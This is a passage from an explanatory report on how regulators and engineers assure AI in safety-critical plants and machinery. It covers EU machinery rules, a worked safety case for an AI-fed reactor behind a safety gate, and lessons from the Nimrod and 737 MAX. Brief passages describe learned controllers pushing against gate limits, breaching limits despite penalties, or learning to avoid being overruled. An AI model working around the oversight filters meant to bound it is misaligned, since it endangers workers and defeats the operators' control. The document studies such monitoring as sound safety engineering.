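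The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) runs a parallel programme for releases that could harm people off the site. The company sends the EPA a risk management plan and updates it every five years, or within six months of a change that requires a new hazard analysis. The EPA may therefore learn of an AI's new role after the AI is already in use.

### What plant regulators have said about AI

None of these regimes has a special approval route for AI. HSE said in 2024 that existing health and safety law applies to AI at work. It expects employers to assess and control the risks of any use that affects health and safety, including cyber security threats. This approach fits a goal-setting system, but it gives the reactor's operator little help deciding how much evidence a retrained model needs.

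ONR and the American and Canadian nuclear regulators published a joint paper on AI in the same year. It suggests judging an application by how serious an AI failure would be and how much autonomy the AI has. An AI that adjusted cooling by itself would receive far more scrutiny than one that sorted inspection photographs for an engineer.

The American nuclear regulator has also compared its existing guidance with what AI would require. *GURU* (2026), a paper on automating engineering work at critical facilities, reports that in this assessment the regulator expects physics-based models in safety-significant roles. It also cites operating experience with digital controls, where the main common-cause concern was software faults shared by every identical copy. Two copies of one trained network would therefore provide little more protection than one, even on separate computers.

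### Robots and other machinery in Europe

Most machinery in the European Union reaches the market without outside review. The manufacturer assesses the risks and compiles a technical file of drawings, calculations and test results. It then signs a declaration that the machine complies and attaches the CE mark. It keeps the file for at least ten years in case a national authority asks for it. For a robot arm, the file would contain the evidence that the arm meets ISO 10218.

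The Machinery Regulation, which replaces a 2006 directive from 20 January 2027, requires an independent body to assess any safety component with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning". If a machine has a safety system of this kind built in, the body must assess that system but not the rest of the machine. It must also approve later changes that could affect compliance.

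This rule could cover a camera system trained to detect people and stop the arm when it sees one. It would not cover a learned controller that plans the arm's movements behind a verified shield, because the shield performs the safety function. This gives manufacturers a reason to keep AI out of the safety function. But the wording leaves room for dispute over whether the rule covers a network that the manufacturer trains and then freezes, since it no longer evolves in use.

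Anyone who makes a "substantial modification" after the sale takes on the manufacturer's duties. This is a physical or digital change that the manufacturer did not plan for, that creates a new hazard or increases a risk, and that calls for further protective measures. A factory that retrained a robot's person detector with its own data could become responsible for the whole assessment.

### The Digital Omnibus

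Until this year, AI safety components in machinery were also due to come under the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, which cover matters such as data governance, cyber security and quality management. In May 2026 EU lawmakers agreed the Digital Omnibus on AI, which removed machinery from the direct scope of those rules to avoid duplication. The European Commission now has until August 2028 to add AI requirements to the Machinery Regulation through a delegated act, which amends details of a law without a full legislative procedure.

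*Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers* (Ståhl and Romani, 2026) sets out the European Trade Union Confederation's objection. It describes a forklift whose AI fails to recognise a colleague and does not brake. The driver stops in time, but has no record showing whether the sensors, the training data or the AI was at fault. The unions fear that the replacement rules will be weaker, and that a narrower definition of "safety component" could exclude systems such as AI-supported braking. Manufacturers may use standards written for the AI Act in the meantime, but Ståhl and Romani point out that a standard cannot create a protection that the law does not contain.

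Their criticism is partly right. The Machinery Regulation has no equivalent of the AI Act's detailed duties on training data, which matter for a detector whose training data may not include a worker crouching behind boxes. But it does require the control system of a self-evolving machine to keep the machine within its defined task and movement space. It also requires software-based safety systems to record data on their decisions, which must be kept for a year. This would provide part of the record missing from the forklift example, although the data is for national authorities and the driver has no right to see it.

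The change delays a protection for workers by up to a year and leaves it uncertain what will follow. Workers did not yet have this protection, because the original AI Act would have applied its high-risk rules for AI in products only from August 2027.

The AI Act's requirements reach aviation through the sector's own rules, and the same arrangement is now planned for machinery. But EASA examines designs before the aircraft fly, whereas most machinery manufacturers certify their own products. A gap in the written requirements is therefore more serious for machinery, because often nobody outside the company will check for what the rules left out.

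### The missing standard for AI in functional safety

Machinery manufacturers and plant operators both need a standard for AI that affects safety functions. ISO and IEC are preparing one, TS 22440, in three parts covering requirements, guidance and examples. It builds on the 2024 technical report that sorted AI by its influence on safety functions. ELISA still listed it as a draft in June 2026 and noted that it includes an appendix on classifying and qualifying AI tools, such as programs that write or test safety software.

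Even when finished, it will be a technical specification, which ranks below a full international standard. Regulators and independent assessors can refer to it, but following it will not automatically show that a product meets the law. For now, the reactor's operator can use IEC 61511 for the trip and has to make its own argument about the AI's effect on the demand rate.

The table lists the main documents and what makes a company revise or resubmit them.

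| Sector | Document | Reviewer | Trigger for revision or resubmission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civil aircraft | Certification plan, safety assessment, software plan and accomplishment summary | FAA or EASA, before approval | A major change; new assurance for each version of a trained AI |
| Aircraft with novel technology | Issue paper (FAA) or special condition (FAA and EASA), with the evidence it calls for | FAA or EASA, during certification | A change outside the agreed means of compliance |
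| Large British chemical site | COMAH safety report | HSE and the environmental regulator, which examine it | Five years; a major accident; new knowledge; a modification with significant consequences for major accidents |
| British offshore installation | Safety case | HSE and the offshore environmental regulator, which must accept it | A material change; thorough review every five years |
| British nuclear site | Safety case under the site licence | The licensee's own reviewers and, for significant matters, ONR | A modification, graded by its effect on safety; full review about every ten years |
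| American chemical plant | Hazard analysis and change records | The employer; OSHA can inspect | Any change except a replacement in kind; hazard analysis every five years |
| American plant with off-site risk | Risk management plan | EPA, which receives it | Five years; within six months of a change that needs a new hazard analysis |
| Machinery in the EU | Technical file | The manufacturer; an independent body for self-evolving safety functions | A substantial modification; a change to a design that the independent body approved |

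## A safety case for an AI-run plant, written out

A British operator that lets an AI control part of a large chemical site has to justify this in its COMAH safety report, and has no finished standard to follow. There is a precedent in military aviation, where Rowanhill and colleagues wrote a safety argument for a neural network that flies an aircraft behind a barrier filter. They designed the argument to satisfy MIL-HDBK-516C, the US military's handbook of airworthiness criteria.

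### How a filter changes what engineers must verify

The handbook assumes that an aircraft is safe if engineers have verified both the controller and the vehicle. Engineers cannot finish verifying a controller that is a neural network. Rowanhill and colleagues estimate that the testing would take hundreds of billions of hours.

When engineers use a filter, they verify the filter and need to show less about the controller and the vehicle. For example, they might show that the network's commands arrive on time and in the right format, without showing that the commands are good. The handbook does not provide for this substitution, so someone has to explain to the reviewer why it is valid.

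Rowanhill and colleagues checked whether the usual methods would work for each relevant criterion in the handbook's sections on system safety and computer systems. Only two criteria needed an argument, because the usual methods would require complete verification of the network. Criterion 14.3.3 requires an evaluation of how the software could contribute to hazards, and criterion 15.2.3 requires a plan for verifying every function of the system. The argument fully meets 15.2.3 but only partly meets 14.3.3, because it covers only the hazards that the filter's limits prevent.

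The argument's top claim is that the control system stays safe even when the network issues an unsafe command. Much of the support concerns the barrier function. Besides the signed-off limit, the vehicle model, the disturbance table and the delays described earlier, engineers have to supply:

- a model of how closely the vehicle follows commands, with simulations showing that the error is acceptable
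- plots of the vehicle's behaviour in representative cases
- an analysis of corner cases, with plots and an expert review
- the same for conditions outside normal operation.

The evidence on following commands is easy to overlook, as the X-62A's overshoot of its g limit showed.

The full argument needs 51 pieces of evidence. The largest group is proofs and other mathematics, and only one item is performance testing, so a reviewer who distrusts the models has little else to rely on. The argument describes an abstract design, and nobody had yet collected the evidence for it. The count of two criteria may be too low, because Rowanhill and colleagues had no time to analyse other important sections of the handbook, including those on systems and control behaviour.

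### An argument from three properties

Another form of argument starts from the AI instead of the filter. It uses the three properties in the FAA's roadmap that engineers call the overarching properties: intent, correctness and innocuity. Holloway explains them in *Understanding the Overarching Properties*, a 2019 NASA memorandum, but notes that it is not official guidance.

*Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (Paul, Prince and colleagues, 2026) applies the properties to a hypothetical system that keeps an aircraft on the runway's centre line after touchdown. Three cameras each feed a neural network that estimates the aircraft's heading and its distance from the line. A flight computer compares the three estimates and steers the aircraft. A failure could destroy the aircraft, so the system needs design assurance level A.

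To show intent, the developer argues that the requirements capture what the system's users need and that the training data matches the conditions in which the system will operate. To show correctness, the developer tests the network against those requirements using data kept separate from the training data.

Innocuity is harder, because nobody can identify the part of a network that serves no requirement. Paul and colleagues instead list the ways the network could fail and require a safeguard against each, either in the network or in the equipment that uses its output. For example, a network cannot detect its own error on an ordinary picture, so the flight computer has to raise an alert if all three estimates disagree for ten cycles in a row.

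That safeguard works only if the networks make different mistakes. The network that Paul and colleagues chose had an average error score of 15.7 on night images, against 2.7 to 3.7 in other conditions. If all three units run the same network, a dark runway could lead them to agree on a wrong answer. Checking a network against the one-in-a-billion limit for catastrophic failures would also require measuring its failure probability, and Paul and colleagues leave open how to do that.

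This form suits an AI that does the measuring, because a gate would depend on the AI's estimate. The filter argument is easier to support for a reactor with its own sensors. Even then, it is useful to borrow a habit from the work on overarching properties, where some engineers attach "defeaters" (recorded reasons why a claim might be false) to their arguments.

### The model case: claim and operating domain

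The following safety case is an illustration for the reactor in earlier examples. Its figures are invented, but the task is realistic. *Safe Deployment of Offline Reinforcement Learning via Input Convex Action Correction* (2025) describes an AI that adjusts the feed of the chemical that starts the reaction in a simulated polymer reactor.

Here the AI proposes a feed rate every ten seconds. A small program on a separate computer, the gate, passes that rate or lowers it to the highest rate the gate allows. Ordinary controls run the cooling. The two-channel trip still shuts off the feed at 8 bar if everything else fails.

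The top claim is that, whatever feed rates the AI proposes, the reactor ruptures less than once in 100,000 years. It applies only within this operating domain:

- The plant uses one approved recipe, with at most 1,000 kg of feed per batch.
- The stirrer is running and the cooling water is below 25°C when the feed starts.
- The AI proposes feed rates and nothing else. It has no part in the cooling, the alarms or the trip.
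- The AI controls the feed only while the gate is on. Otherwise the ordinary control system takes over.
- Staff test both channels of the trip every year.

On the earlier figures, the reactor would rupture 4.6 times in a million years, below the target of ten. The case therefore still holds if excursions rise from 0.1 to about 0.22 a year, or one every four and a half years.

Seven claims support the top claim. Each has an owner, who must reopen the claim if its evidence changes.

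| Claim | Evidence | Owner | Strongest doubt | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The limit is right | Vessel pressure test; laboratory tests of the reacting mixture | Process safety engineer | A second reaction may start just above the normal temperature | Heat samples well past the highest temperature the vessel could reach without cooling; add a temperature limit if a second reaction appears |
| The gate calculates the allowed feed rates correctly | Proof of the formula; code tests; outside review | Control software engineer | Dirt in the cooling pipes may make the formula too optimistic | Measure the cooling before each batch and use the lower of the measured and design values |
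| The measurements are good enough | Calibration records; laboratory samples | Instrument engineer | No sensor shows how much feed has yet to react | Estimate it from two meters and allow for the worst error in both |
| The fallback works from every allowed state | Trip tests; valve closing times; peak pressure calculated without cooling | Operations engineer | Material in the vessel keeps reacting after the feed stops | The gate caps unreacted feed at 50 kg |
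| The AI has no other route to the valve | Network drawings; access records; attempts to write from the AI's account | Security manager | Someone may widen the AI's access for convenience | A physical key protects the gate's settings; staff repeat the test after every access change |
| Dangerous excursions stay at or below 0.1 a year | Equipment failure records; simulations with the AI; plant logs | Operations manager | The AI may work at the edge of what the gate allows | Keep the 6-bar ceiling on operating pressure; withdraw the AI after two excursions in 12 months |
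| The gate does no harm | Simulations of refused proposals; restart tests | Production manager | A pause cools the mixture, so feed added afterwards reacts slowly and builds up | The 50 kg cap also applies after a pause |

### Whether the limit is right

The T2 Laboratories explosion shows why the limit needs laboratory evidence. After cooling failed, an unintended second reaction began at 390°F, only slightly above the normal production temperature, according to EHS Today's *CSB: Inadequate Reactor Cooling System Likely Culprit in T2 Explosion*. The company had not recognised the danger despite several near-misses.

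A relief valve may not protect a plant against a reaction that its safety analysis missed. In November 2024 a reactor at a food-colouring plant in Kentucky exploded and killed two workers. Safety+Health's *Fatal blast leads to call for better awareness of equipment limitations* reports that the US Chemical Safety Board found the emergency relief system needed to be four times larger and the company did not fully understand how its ingredients could react. A gate that perfectly enforced the wrong limit would not have prevented this explosion.

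If a second reaction can occur, the AI needs a temperature limit as well as a pressure limit. *Reinforcement Learning-based Control via Y-wise Affine Neural Networks (YANNs)* (2025) describes a simulated reactor that has to stay below 480 K because of a second reaction. A learning controller crossed that limit at least once in each of two training trials, despite a large penalty for doing so.

### Why stopping the feed may not be enough

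The gate needs a rule for the highest safe feed rate. Zhou and Matias (2026), in *A Theory-Guided Advanced Regulatory Control Synthesis for Cooling-Limited Exothermic Semi-Batch Reactors*, give a heat balance for reactors of this type. At constant temperature, a feed rate *u* is feasible if

*G* + *H*(*u*) ≤ *Q*

where *G* is the heat the reaction gives off, *H*(*u*) is the heat the incoming feed brings with it, and *Q* is the most heat the cooling can remove. If the cooling can cope with the feed shut off, at least one feed rate (zero) is always feasible. If it cannot, no choice of feed rate is enough, and the plant has to rely on its other protections.

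Cold feed passes the heat balance easily because it brings in little heat, but the balance misses the heat the feed gives off later when it reacts. Closing the feed valve does not remove unreacted material already in the vessel. *Runaway reactions. Part 2 Causes of Accidents in selected CSB case histories*, from the EU's Joint Research Centre, warns that if cooling fails, this material may react uncontrollably and burst the vessel.

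The original trip specification allowed 0.5 bar for this material. Suppose each kilogram of unreacted feed can add 0.01 bar without cooling. The allowance then covers 50 kg. With *m* kilograms in the vessel, the peak pressure after a trip is

8 + 1 + 0.2 + 0.01*m*

where the 1 bar is the rise while the valves close and the 0.2 bar is the sensor error. At 50 kg the peak is 9.7 bar. If the AI feeds quickly while the mixture is cool, 100 kg might build up, and the peak would be 10.2 bar. The vessel would pass its 10-bar limit even though every part of the trip worked. The fallback claim therefore depends on the gate capping the unreacted feed.

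No sensor measures the amount of unreacted material, so the gate estimates it as the amount fed minus the amount reacted, which is calculated from the heat released. After 1,000 kg of feed, a 1 per cent error in each measurement can throw the estimate off by 20 kg. To keep the true amount below 50 kg, the gate must therefore keep its estimate below 30 kg.

If the estimate is 27 kg, the gate allows at most (30 − 27)/10 = 0.3 kg per second until the next check, assuming none of the new feed reacts in that time. If the flow meter could be wrong by 4 per cent, the total error could reach 50 kg, and the gate would have to stop the feed before the batch ended. Better meters would therefore increase output as well as safety.

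### Keeping demands rare

The claim about excursions is the hardest to support because it depends partly on the AI. Zhou and Matias prove that, under their assumptions, the fastest batch runs at the temperature limit whenever the cooling is on. Training an AI to maximise output therefore rewards it for staying close to that limit.

A language model may also handle disturbances badly. *Safety-Gated Agentic Supervisory Control on a Coupled Distillation Benchmark* (Rosenthal, 2026) tested a language model that set the purity targets for a simulated distillation column every five minutes. The model reached new targets better than a conventional predictive controller in some conditions, but its error after disturbances was about ten times as large. The example safety case therefore leaves temperature control to the ordinary system.

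*Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) describes how robot controllers can learn to avoid being overruled if they are trained with the same filter they will have in use. But spacecraft-docking tests by Hamilton and colleagues show that penalising agents for the filter's interventions during training is unreliable. Agents trained with a penalty did about as well without the filter as with it in the three-dimensional task, but in the two-dimensional task their success rate fell from 73 per cent with the filter to 46 per cent without it.

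The operator should therefore base the claim on plant records and treat any benefit from training as extra. If excursions occur 0.1 times a year, the chance of two or more in a year is about one in 200. Two excursions in 12 months are strong evidence that the assumption is wrong, which is why the case calls for withdrawing the AI at that point. But if the AI caused an average of one excursion a year, the rule would have only about a one in four chance of catching this in the first year, so the operator also needs earlier warning signs, such as how often the pressure passes 7 bar.

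### When the gate gets in the way

*What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) gives measures for the last claim. A gate is "sound" if it never lets an unsafe sequence of actions through, and "transparent" if it never alters a safe one. The "utility loss" is the share of safe proposals that the gate alters. If the reactor's gate lowers 50 of 10,000 safe proposals, the utility loss is 0.5 per cent.

Rosenthal found that a badly placed target can make a gate intervene constantly. The gate simulated each proposal 30 minutes ahead and checked the result against nine limits. It intervened 590 times in 250 test runs, and 534 of those interventions arose because the column's purity target sat exactly on a safety limit. Even a well-behaved controller could not run the column properly at that setting. Switching the gate off would have been the wrong remedy, because it also stopped 318 harmful proposals. For the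 reactor, the operator should keep production targets away from the gate's limits and check this before the AI starts.

The gate also has to respond safely to its own faults. *Trust Is Not a Score* (2026) proposes that a failed or unknown result from a required check should block the action. In the reactor, blocking means closing the feed valve, which is safe only because the gate has already capped the amount of unreacted material.

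### Which changes need a new argument

*Physical AI* (2026) points out that changes in hardware, software, permissions or surroundings can make the original tests a poor description of the machine in use. The reactor's change log therefore records which claims need to be reassessed after each change.

| Change | New argument? | Claims reopened |
|---|---|---|
| Retrain the AI, with the same inputs and permissions | No, if the claims still hold | None, but the operations manager checks the excursion claim |
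| Replace the flow meter with a different model | Yes | Measurements, allowed feed rates |
| Raise the cap on unreacted feed from 50 to 60 kg | Yes | Limit, allowed feed rates, fallback |
| Fit a slower feed valve | Yes | Fallback |
| Let the AI adjust the cooling | Yes | All except the limit |
| Approve a new recipe or a larger batch | Yes | All except the AI's route to the valve |
| Install a security update on the gate's computer | No, if all tests pass again | Allowed feed rates and route to the valve, until the tests pass |

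A small change to a recipe can matter more to safety than a new AI. At Synthron, an American maker of paint additives, managers scaled up a recipe to fill a slightly larger order and put all the extra ingredient in at the start. The reaction then released energy more than twice as fast, which overwhelmed the cooling, according to CSB's *Synthron Case Study* (2007). Under the model case, the new recipe would have been outside the operating domain.

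Retraining is different because the gate's formulas contain no term for the AI. Baheri and Wei (2026), in *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents*, prove a similar result for software agents. Their bound on the risk of irreversible harm holds for every controller that obeys the filter, so a company can replace the AI without recalculating the bound. In a test with seven controllers, six of them built on language models, none caused an unsafe outcome in 1,050 attempts. By itself, that record is consistent with a failure rate of up to about one in 350, so the assurance comes mainly from the proof.

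The proof assumes that an action has the same effect whoever chose it. This is true of a feed valve in the short run, but over months, an AI that runs the reactor hotter might leave more dirt in the cooling pipes, making the same feed rate less safe. Measuring the cooling before each batch deals with this.

A retrained AI could still cause more excursions by other means. Before release, the operations manager runs the old and new versions through the same simulated disturbances, then lets the new version propose feed rates for a month without controlling the valve. If the gate would have lowered the new version's proposals much more often, the company does not release it.

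### Figures to report

The operator reports a short list of figures to the regulator each year. Each has an expected value and a level at which someone must act.

| Figure | Expected value | Action level |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous excursions | 0.1 a year | Two in 12 months: the AI loses control of the feed |
| Demands on the trip | 0.01 a year | Any: investigate before restarting |
| Times the pressure passes 7 bar | The rate before the AI | Twice that rate in any quarter |
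| Refused or lowered proposals per 1,000 | The rate in simulation | Twice that rate |
| Safe proposals that the gate altered | The share found in trials | Twice that share |
| Hours with one trip channel bypassed | Under 100 a year | 100 hours |
| Hours with the AI in control and the gate off | None | Any |
| Trip channels that fail a test | One in about 57 years | Any |
| Gap between estimated and sampled unreacted feed | Under 20 kg | 20 kg |

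The bypass allowance comes from the trip calculation. A single channel fails about ten times as often as the pair, so 100 hours a year on one channel raises the trip's average failure probability by about 10 per cent. Running with the gate off is worse, because the AI may have learned to depend on the gate. According to *Safety Filtering While Training* (2024), such dependence is harmless as long as the filter stays on.

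A count of refusals is of little use without details of each one. Rosenthal's gate recorded the rejected proposal, the limit that triggered the refusal, the margin to each of the nine limits, and the command the gate used instead. The reactor's log should also record the AI's version, so that the yearly average does not hide a rise in refusals after retraining.

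## How well written safety cases have worked

The reactor's safety case works only if people notice when its assumptions stop being true. Organisations failed to notice this with Britain's Nimrod aircraft, which had a safety case, and with the Boeing 737 MAX, which did not.

### The Nimrod

On 2 September 2006 an RAF Nimrod, a maritime reconnaissance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in mid-air. All 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the inquiry, concluded in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that fuel had most likely overflowed during refuelling and reached a hot-air duct in the lower fuselage.

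BAE Systems, which made the Nimrod, and the Ministry of Defence had completed a safety case for the aircraft the year before. *Normalisation of Deviance*, in the London Review of Books, quotes the Nimrod review's finding that the work took nearly four years and cost over £400,000. The Military Aviation Authority's *Manual of Air System Safety Cases* lists the safety case's errors, including these four.

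| Statement in the safety case | Actual condition |
|---|---|
| A system in the bay would detect and suppress a fire | The bay had no such system |
| The hot-air duct was in use only during engine start | Crews routinely used it throughout the flight |
| Insulation kept the duct's surface cooler than the air inside | The insulation had gaps, and some parts of the duct had none |
| A fuel coupling would leak once in a million flying hours | The fleet had 30 such leaks a year in 1988 and about one a fortnight by 2006 |

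The leak estimate was easy to check. If it was a rate per aircraft, one leak a fortnight would have required 26 million flying hours a year, enough to keep almost 3,000 Nimrods in the air day and night. Crews and mechanics could have corrected the other errors too. But in a 2017 speech, *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, Haddon-Cave said that nobody at the Nimrod's base had helped write the safety case and very few there knew it existed.

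The safety case also omitted the fuel's route into the bay. A valve just ahead of the bay released excess fuel, and earlier flights had shown that this fuel could run back along the fuselage and leak in through the joints. The Military Aviation Authority considers it at least as likely as not that no part of the aircraft failed. The valve and the duct both worked as designed, so even accurate failure rates for the parts would not have revealed the danger.

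The review's summary, reproduced in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, blames a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. That record was weak evidence of safety, because a fleet with a 3 per cent chance of such a fire each year would still have a 40 per cent chance of going 30 years without one. The aircraft had also changed, as the manufacturer fitted permanent refuelling equipment only in about 1989.

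BAE Systems left 40 per cent of the hazards "open" and 30 per cent "unclassified", including the one that caused the fire, and did not tell the ministry how many remained. The ministry's team later rated the fatal hazard as tolerable. QinetiQ, the independent adviser, signed off the work without reading BAE's reports.

Haddon-Cave still wanted to keep safety cases, and judged that a careful one would have prevented the loss. He recommended shorter "risk cases", written in-house with help from the people who fly and maintain the aircraft. Many of his criticisms had been made before. Lord Cullen's inquiry into the 1999 Ladbroke Grove rail crash had heard that operators left consultants to write their safety cases and that auditors checked paperwork instead of the work.

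### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, flight-control software called MCAS pushed the nose down because one sensor wrongly indicated that the aircraft was close to a stall. The FAA reviewed the design and identified three safety issues with MCAS: its reliance on a single sensor, its repeated commands, and its authority over the stabiliser, the tail surface that raises or lowers the nose.

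Boeing first limited MCAS to moving the stabiliser by 0.6 degrees, then raised the limit to 2.5 degrees so that MCAS could also act at low speed. MCAS could activate again each time the pilots adjusted the stabiliser, so two activations that they barely corrected could move it by almost 5 degrees, about eight times the original limit.

Boeing classified an unwanted activation in normal flight as "major". The ban on single failures covers only those with catastrophic effects, so this classification permitted a design with one sensor. But the classification depended on Boeing's assumption that pilots would react immediately and correctly. America's National Transportation Safety Board found in *NTSB Safety Recommendations Report Arising from the Boeing 737 MAX-8 Fatal Accidents* that Boeing had not adequately considered how several alerts at once might affect pilots.

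Boeing had a warning about this assumption from a simulator test. One of its own pilots took more than 10 seconds to respond and found the result "catastrophic", according to the House Transportation Committee's investigation. Under the later limit, a full activation lasted just over nine seconds, so a pilot who took 10 seconds to respond would have faced the full 2.5 degrees.

The FAA commissioned an international panel, the Joint Authorities Technical Review, to examine the certification. The panel's report, *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), found that the certification documents did not evaluate MCAS as "a complete and integrated function", according to *FAA failed to properly review 737 MAX jet antistall system*. AVweb's *Review Panel* quotes the report's finding that the FAA, which had delegated much of the work to Boeing, had "inadequate awareness" of MCAS.

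The FAA certified the 737 MAX by checking compliance with listed requirements. Boeing wrote safety assessments, but nobody had to maintain one safety case covering the whole aircraft in service. The Military Aviation Authority explains that in civil aviation, manufacturers, maintenance organisations and airlines each make their own safety arguments, which works because airliners fly in stable, well-understood conditions.

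Both regimes have therefore failed, and two accidents cannot show which fails more often. The errors were similar in that the Nimrod safety case described an aircraft that differed from the one in service, and Boeing kept an optimistic assumption about pilots after giving MCAS four times as much authority. A safety case like the reactor's, with a named owner for the claim that the gate does no harm, would have required the owner to reconsider that claim when the limit rose, although the Nimrod shows that the owner might still have approved it.

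### Faults in the reasoning

A safety case can also contain accurate facts that do not support its conclusion. For *A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments*, Greenwell, Knight and colleagues had two reviewers look for faulty reasoning in three real safety cases. One was the case for flying aircraft 1,000 feet apart over Europe, in which Ladkin had found a different error.

| Safety case | Part reviewed | Reviewer A | Reviewer B | Different fallacies found |
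|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reduced vertical separation in Europe | 9 pages of diagrams | 15 | 18 | 29 |
| Swiss store for radioactive waste | 22 pages of text | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Air traffic management across Europe | 2 pages of diagrams | 10 | 8 | 14 |

The most common fault in the first case was irrelevant evidence. For example, the case used four statements to support the claim that the design of the flight crews' training was valid. Three of these were only statements that someone had specified parts of the training, which does not show that the training would work. In the third case, the authors argued that Europe's airspace was safe because each region was safe, but did not consider what happens when a controller hands an aircraft over to the next region.

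The reviewers agreed on only four of the 29 fallacies in the first case, partly because reviewer A stopped marking one repeated error. But even outside the category containing that error, reviewer A found ten fallacies and reviewer B found three, with none in common. The counts therefore depend heavily on the reviewer, and a third reviewer would probably have found more.

The count of 29 shows that organisations publish important safety cases containing errors that a careful outsider can find. It does not mean that the airspace was dangerous, because the study assessed the reasoning and not the systems.

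### Putting a number on confidence

Some researchers want to calculate how much confidence an argument justifies. In *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, Graydon and Holloway (2016) examined twelve methods for doing so. For nine of them, they found examples where the method gave implausible answers. The other three had no worked example they could start from.

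One method combined ratings of the evidence on each hazard into a rating for the claim that engineers had dealt with every hazard. In an example with 21 well-controlled hazards, that rating was 0.801. Graydon and Holloway then replaced the evidence on one hazard with evidence that engineers had failed to control it. The rating fell only to 0.765, which was still acceptable under the method. When they also relabelled 19 of the other hazards as a single hazard, without changing the system or its evidence, the rating dropped to 0.079.

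With another method, reducing confidence that engineers had found all the hazards from 99.9 to 0.1 per cent lowered confidence in the system's safety only from 90 to 86 per cent. An assessor using this method could have been almost certain that the Nimrod safety case had missed a hazard and still rated the aircraft as probably safe.

Bloomfield and Rushby (2026), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, offer a method that avoids these counterexamples. It uses elementary results such as the Fréchet bounds, which limit the probability that several claims are all true, even if nobody knows how the claims are related. If claim *i* is true with probability *pᵢ*, then

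1 − Σ(1 − *pᵢ*) ≤ P(all the claims are true) ≤ the smallest *pᵢ*

The right-hand side means that strong evidence on other hazards cannot make up for one that is probably not controlled. If there is only a 5 per cent chance that engineers have controlled one hazard, the chance that they have controlled all 21 is at most 5 per cent. The left-hand side shows how doubts add up. If the operator is 95 per cent sure of each of the reactor's seven claims, the chance that all seven are true could be as low as 65 per cent. To guarantee at least 99 per cent, the doubts about the seven claims must total no more than 1 per cent.

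The arithmetic is sound, but an analyst has to supply the probabilities. An analyst who wrongly believed that the Nimrod's bay had fire suppression would have entered a high probability and got a high result. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend the calculation as an additional tool but do not use it as the main test of an argument.

### Do safety cases improve decisions?

Graydon and Holloway found only one experiment and one survey among the evidence for the twelve methods. In the experiment, 31 master's students rated steps in arguments on a five-point scale. When a student rated the same step twice, the ratings typically differed by 0.6 to 1 point. One method's predictions differed from the students' ratings by about as much. This is encouraging, but the researchers seem to have used the same ratings to adjust the method and to test it. In the survey, 21 safety experts gave their opinions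 of another method after seeing a presentation about it. Thirteen agreed that it would make assessments more accurate, and the other eight were neutral. The survey did not measure the method's accuracy.

Neither study tested whether safety cases lead to better decisions. Greenwell and colleagues planned controlled trials of a narrower question, whether their list of fallacies would help people spot bad arguments. No controlled study has established that engineers or regulators make safer decisions with a safety case than without one.

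A trial that counted accidents would be impractically large. Suppose safety cases halve the rate of major accidents from one in 1,000 installation-years to one in 2,000. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting this, researchers would need about 47,000 installation-years with safety cases and as many without. With 200 installations in each group, the trial would last 235 years. It would be more practical for researchers to plant dangers in a design and give it to several teams. They could ask half the teams to write a safety case and half to search for hazards, then count the planted dangers each team finds.

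### Leveson's criticism

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argues that safety engineers should try to show that a system is unsafe instead of writing a case that it is safe. People who set out to show that a system is safe tend to look for supporting evidence and explain away anything that contradicts it, a tendency known as confirmation bias. Designers already believe that their system is safe, so another argument for that conclusion adds little.

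A safety case is informative only if its authors would probably have reached a different conclusion about an unsafe system. Suppose 90 per cent of systems are safe, and authors produce a favourable safety case for 95 per cent of the safe systems and 80 per cent of the unsafe ones. A favourable case then raises the chance that a system is safe from 90 to only 91 per cent. If the authors searched hard for danger and approved only 20 per cent of the unsafe systems, a favourable case would raise the chance to 98 per cent.

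The Nimrod safety case supports this criticism. Haddon-Cave called such safety cases "self-fulfilling prophesies" because their authors argued that an aircraft was safe instead of asking what might make it unsafe. The Military Aviation Authority adds that a false claim can discourage further questions. A reader who believed the bay had fire suppression had less reason to ask how a fire might start there.

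Leveson's argument is a strong reason to change how engineers write safety cases but a weaker reason to prefer compliance, because confirmation bias can affect any analysis by people who want a project to go ahead. Boeing's optimism about pilots was in a hazard assessment, which is meant to look for danger.

### Which replies have evidence

Supporters of safety cases reply that authors can record the arguments against their own claims. Assurance 2.0, Bloomfield and Rushby's approach, makes this a central requirement. Its first test is indefeasibility, meaning that no credible doubt remains that could overturn the conclusion. Its second is dialectical examination, in which people actively look for reasons the argument might be wrong. Someone examining the claim about the Nimrod's fire suppression would record a doubt about whether the system was fitted, which a mechanic could settle by inspecting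 the aircraft.

This answers Leveson's point about the task, but no trial shows that it produces safer systems. BAE had recorded the Nimrod's fatal hazard as open, and the ministry accepted the aircraft anyway. Recording a doubt helps only if somebody has the authority to withhold approval until engineers resolve it.

Some direct evidence supports independent assessment. In Greenwell and colleagues' study, two reviewers together found 29 fallacies in the first case, while neither alone found more than 18. That supports using at least two reviewers, although it does not show that the extra findings prevent accidents. Independent assessors also need to read the evidence and know enough about the system to judge it. QinetiQ was independent of BAE but did not read its reports, and the FAA knew too little about MCAS to judge Boeing's work.

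Operating data provide the best evidence because they can show that an assumption is wrong, whatever the author believes. The Nimrod's leak records contradicted an assumption before the accident, as did the record of the sticking gauge at Buncefield. Monitoring of European airspace has repeatedly changed the estimated collision risk. People also have to act on the data. According to the House committee, the FAA estimated after the first 737 MAX crash that without a fix there could be about 15 more fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime. The aircraft kept flying until the second crash.

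### AI as author and reviewer

Reviewing safety arguments by hand is slow and needs expensive experts, so in *Automatically Detecting Fallacies in System Safety Arguments*, Yuan, Manandhar and colleagues proposed using software to help. Engineers have since begun experimenting with large language models to draft and criticise safety cases.

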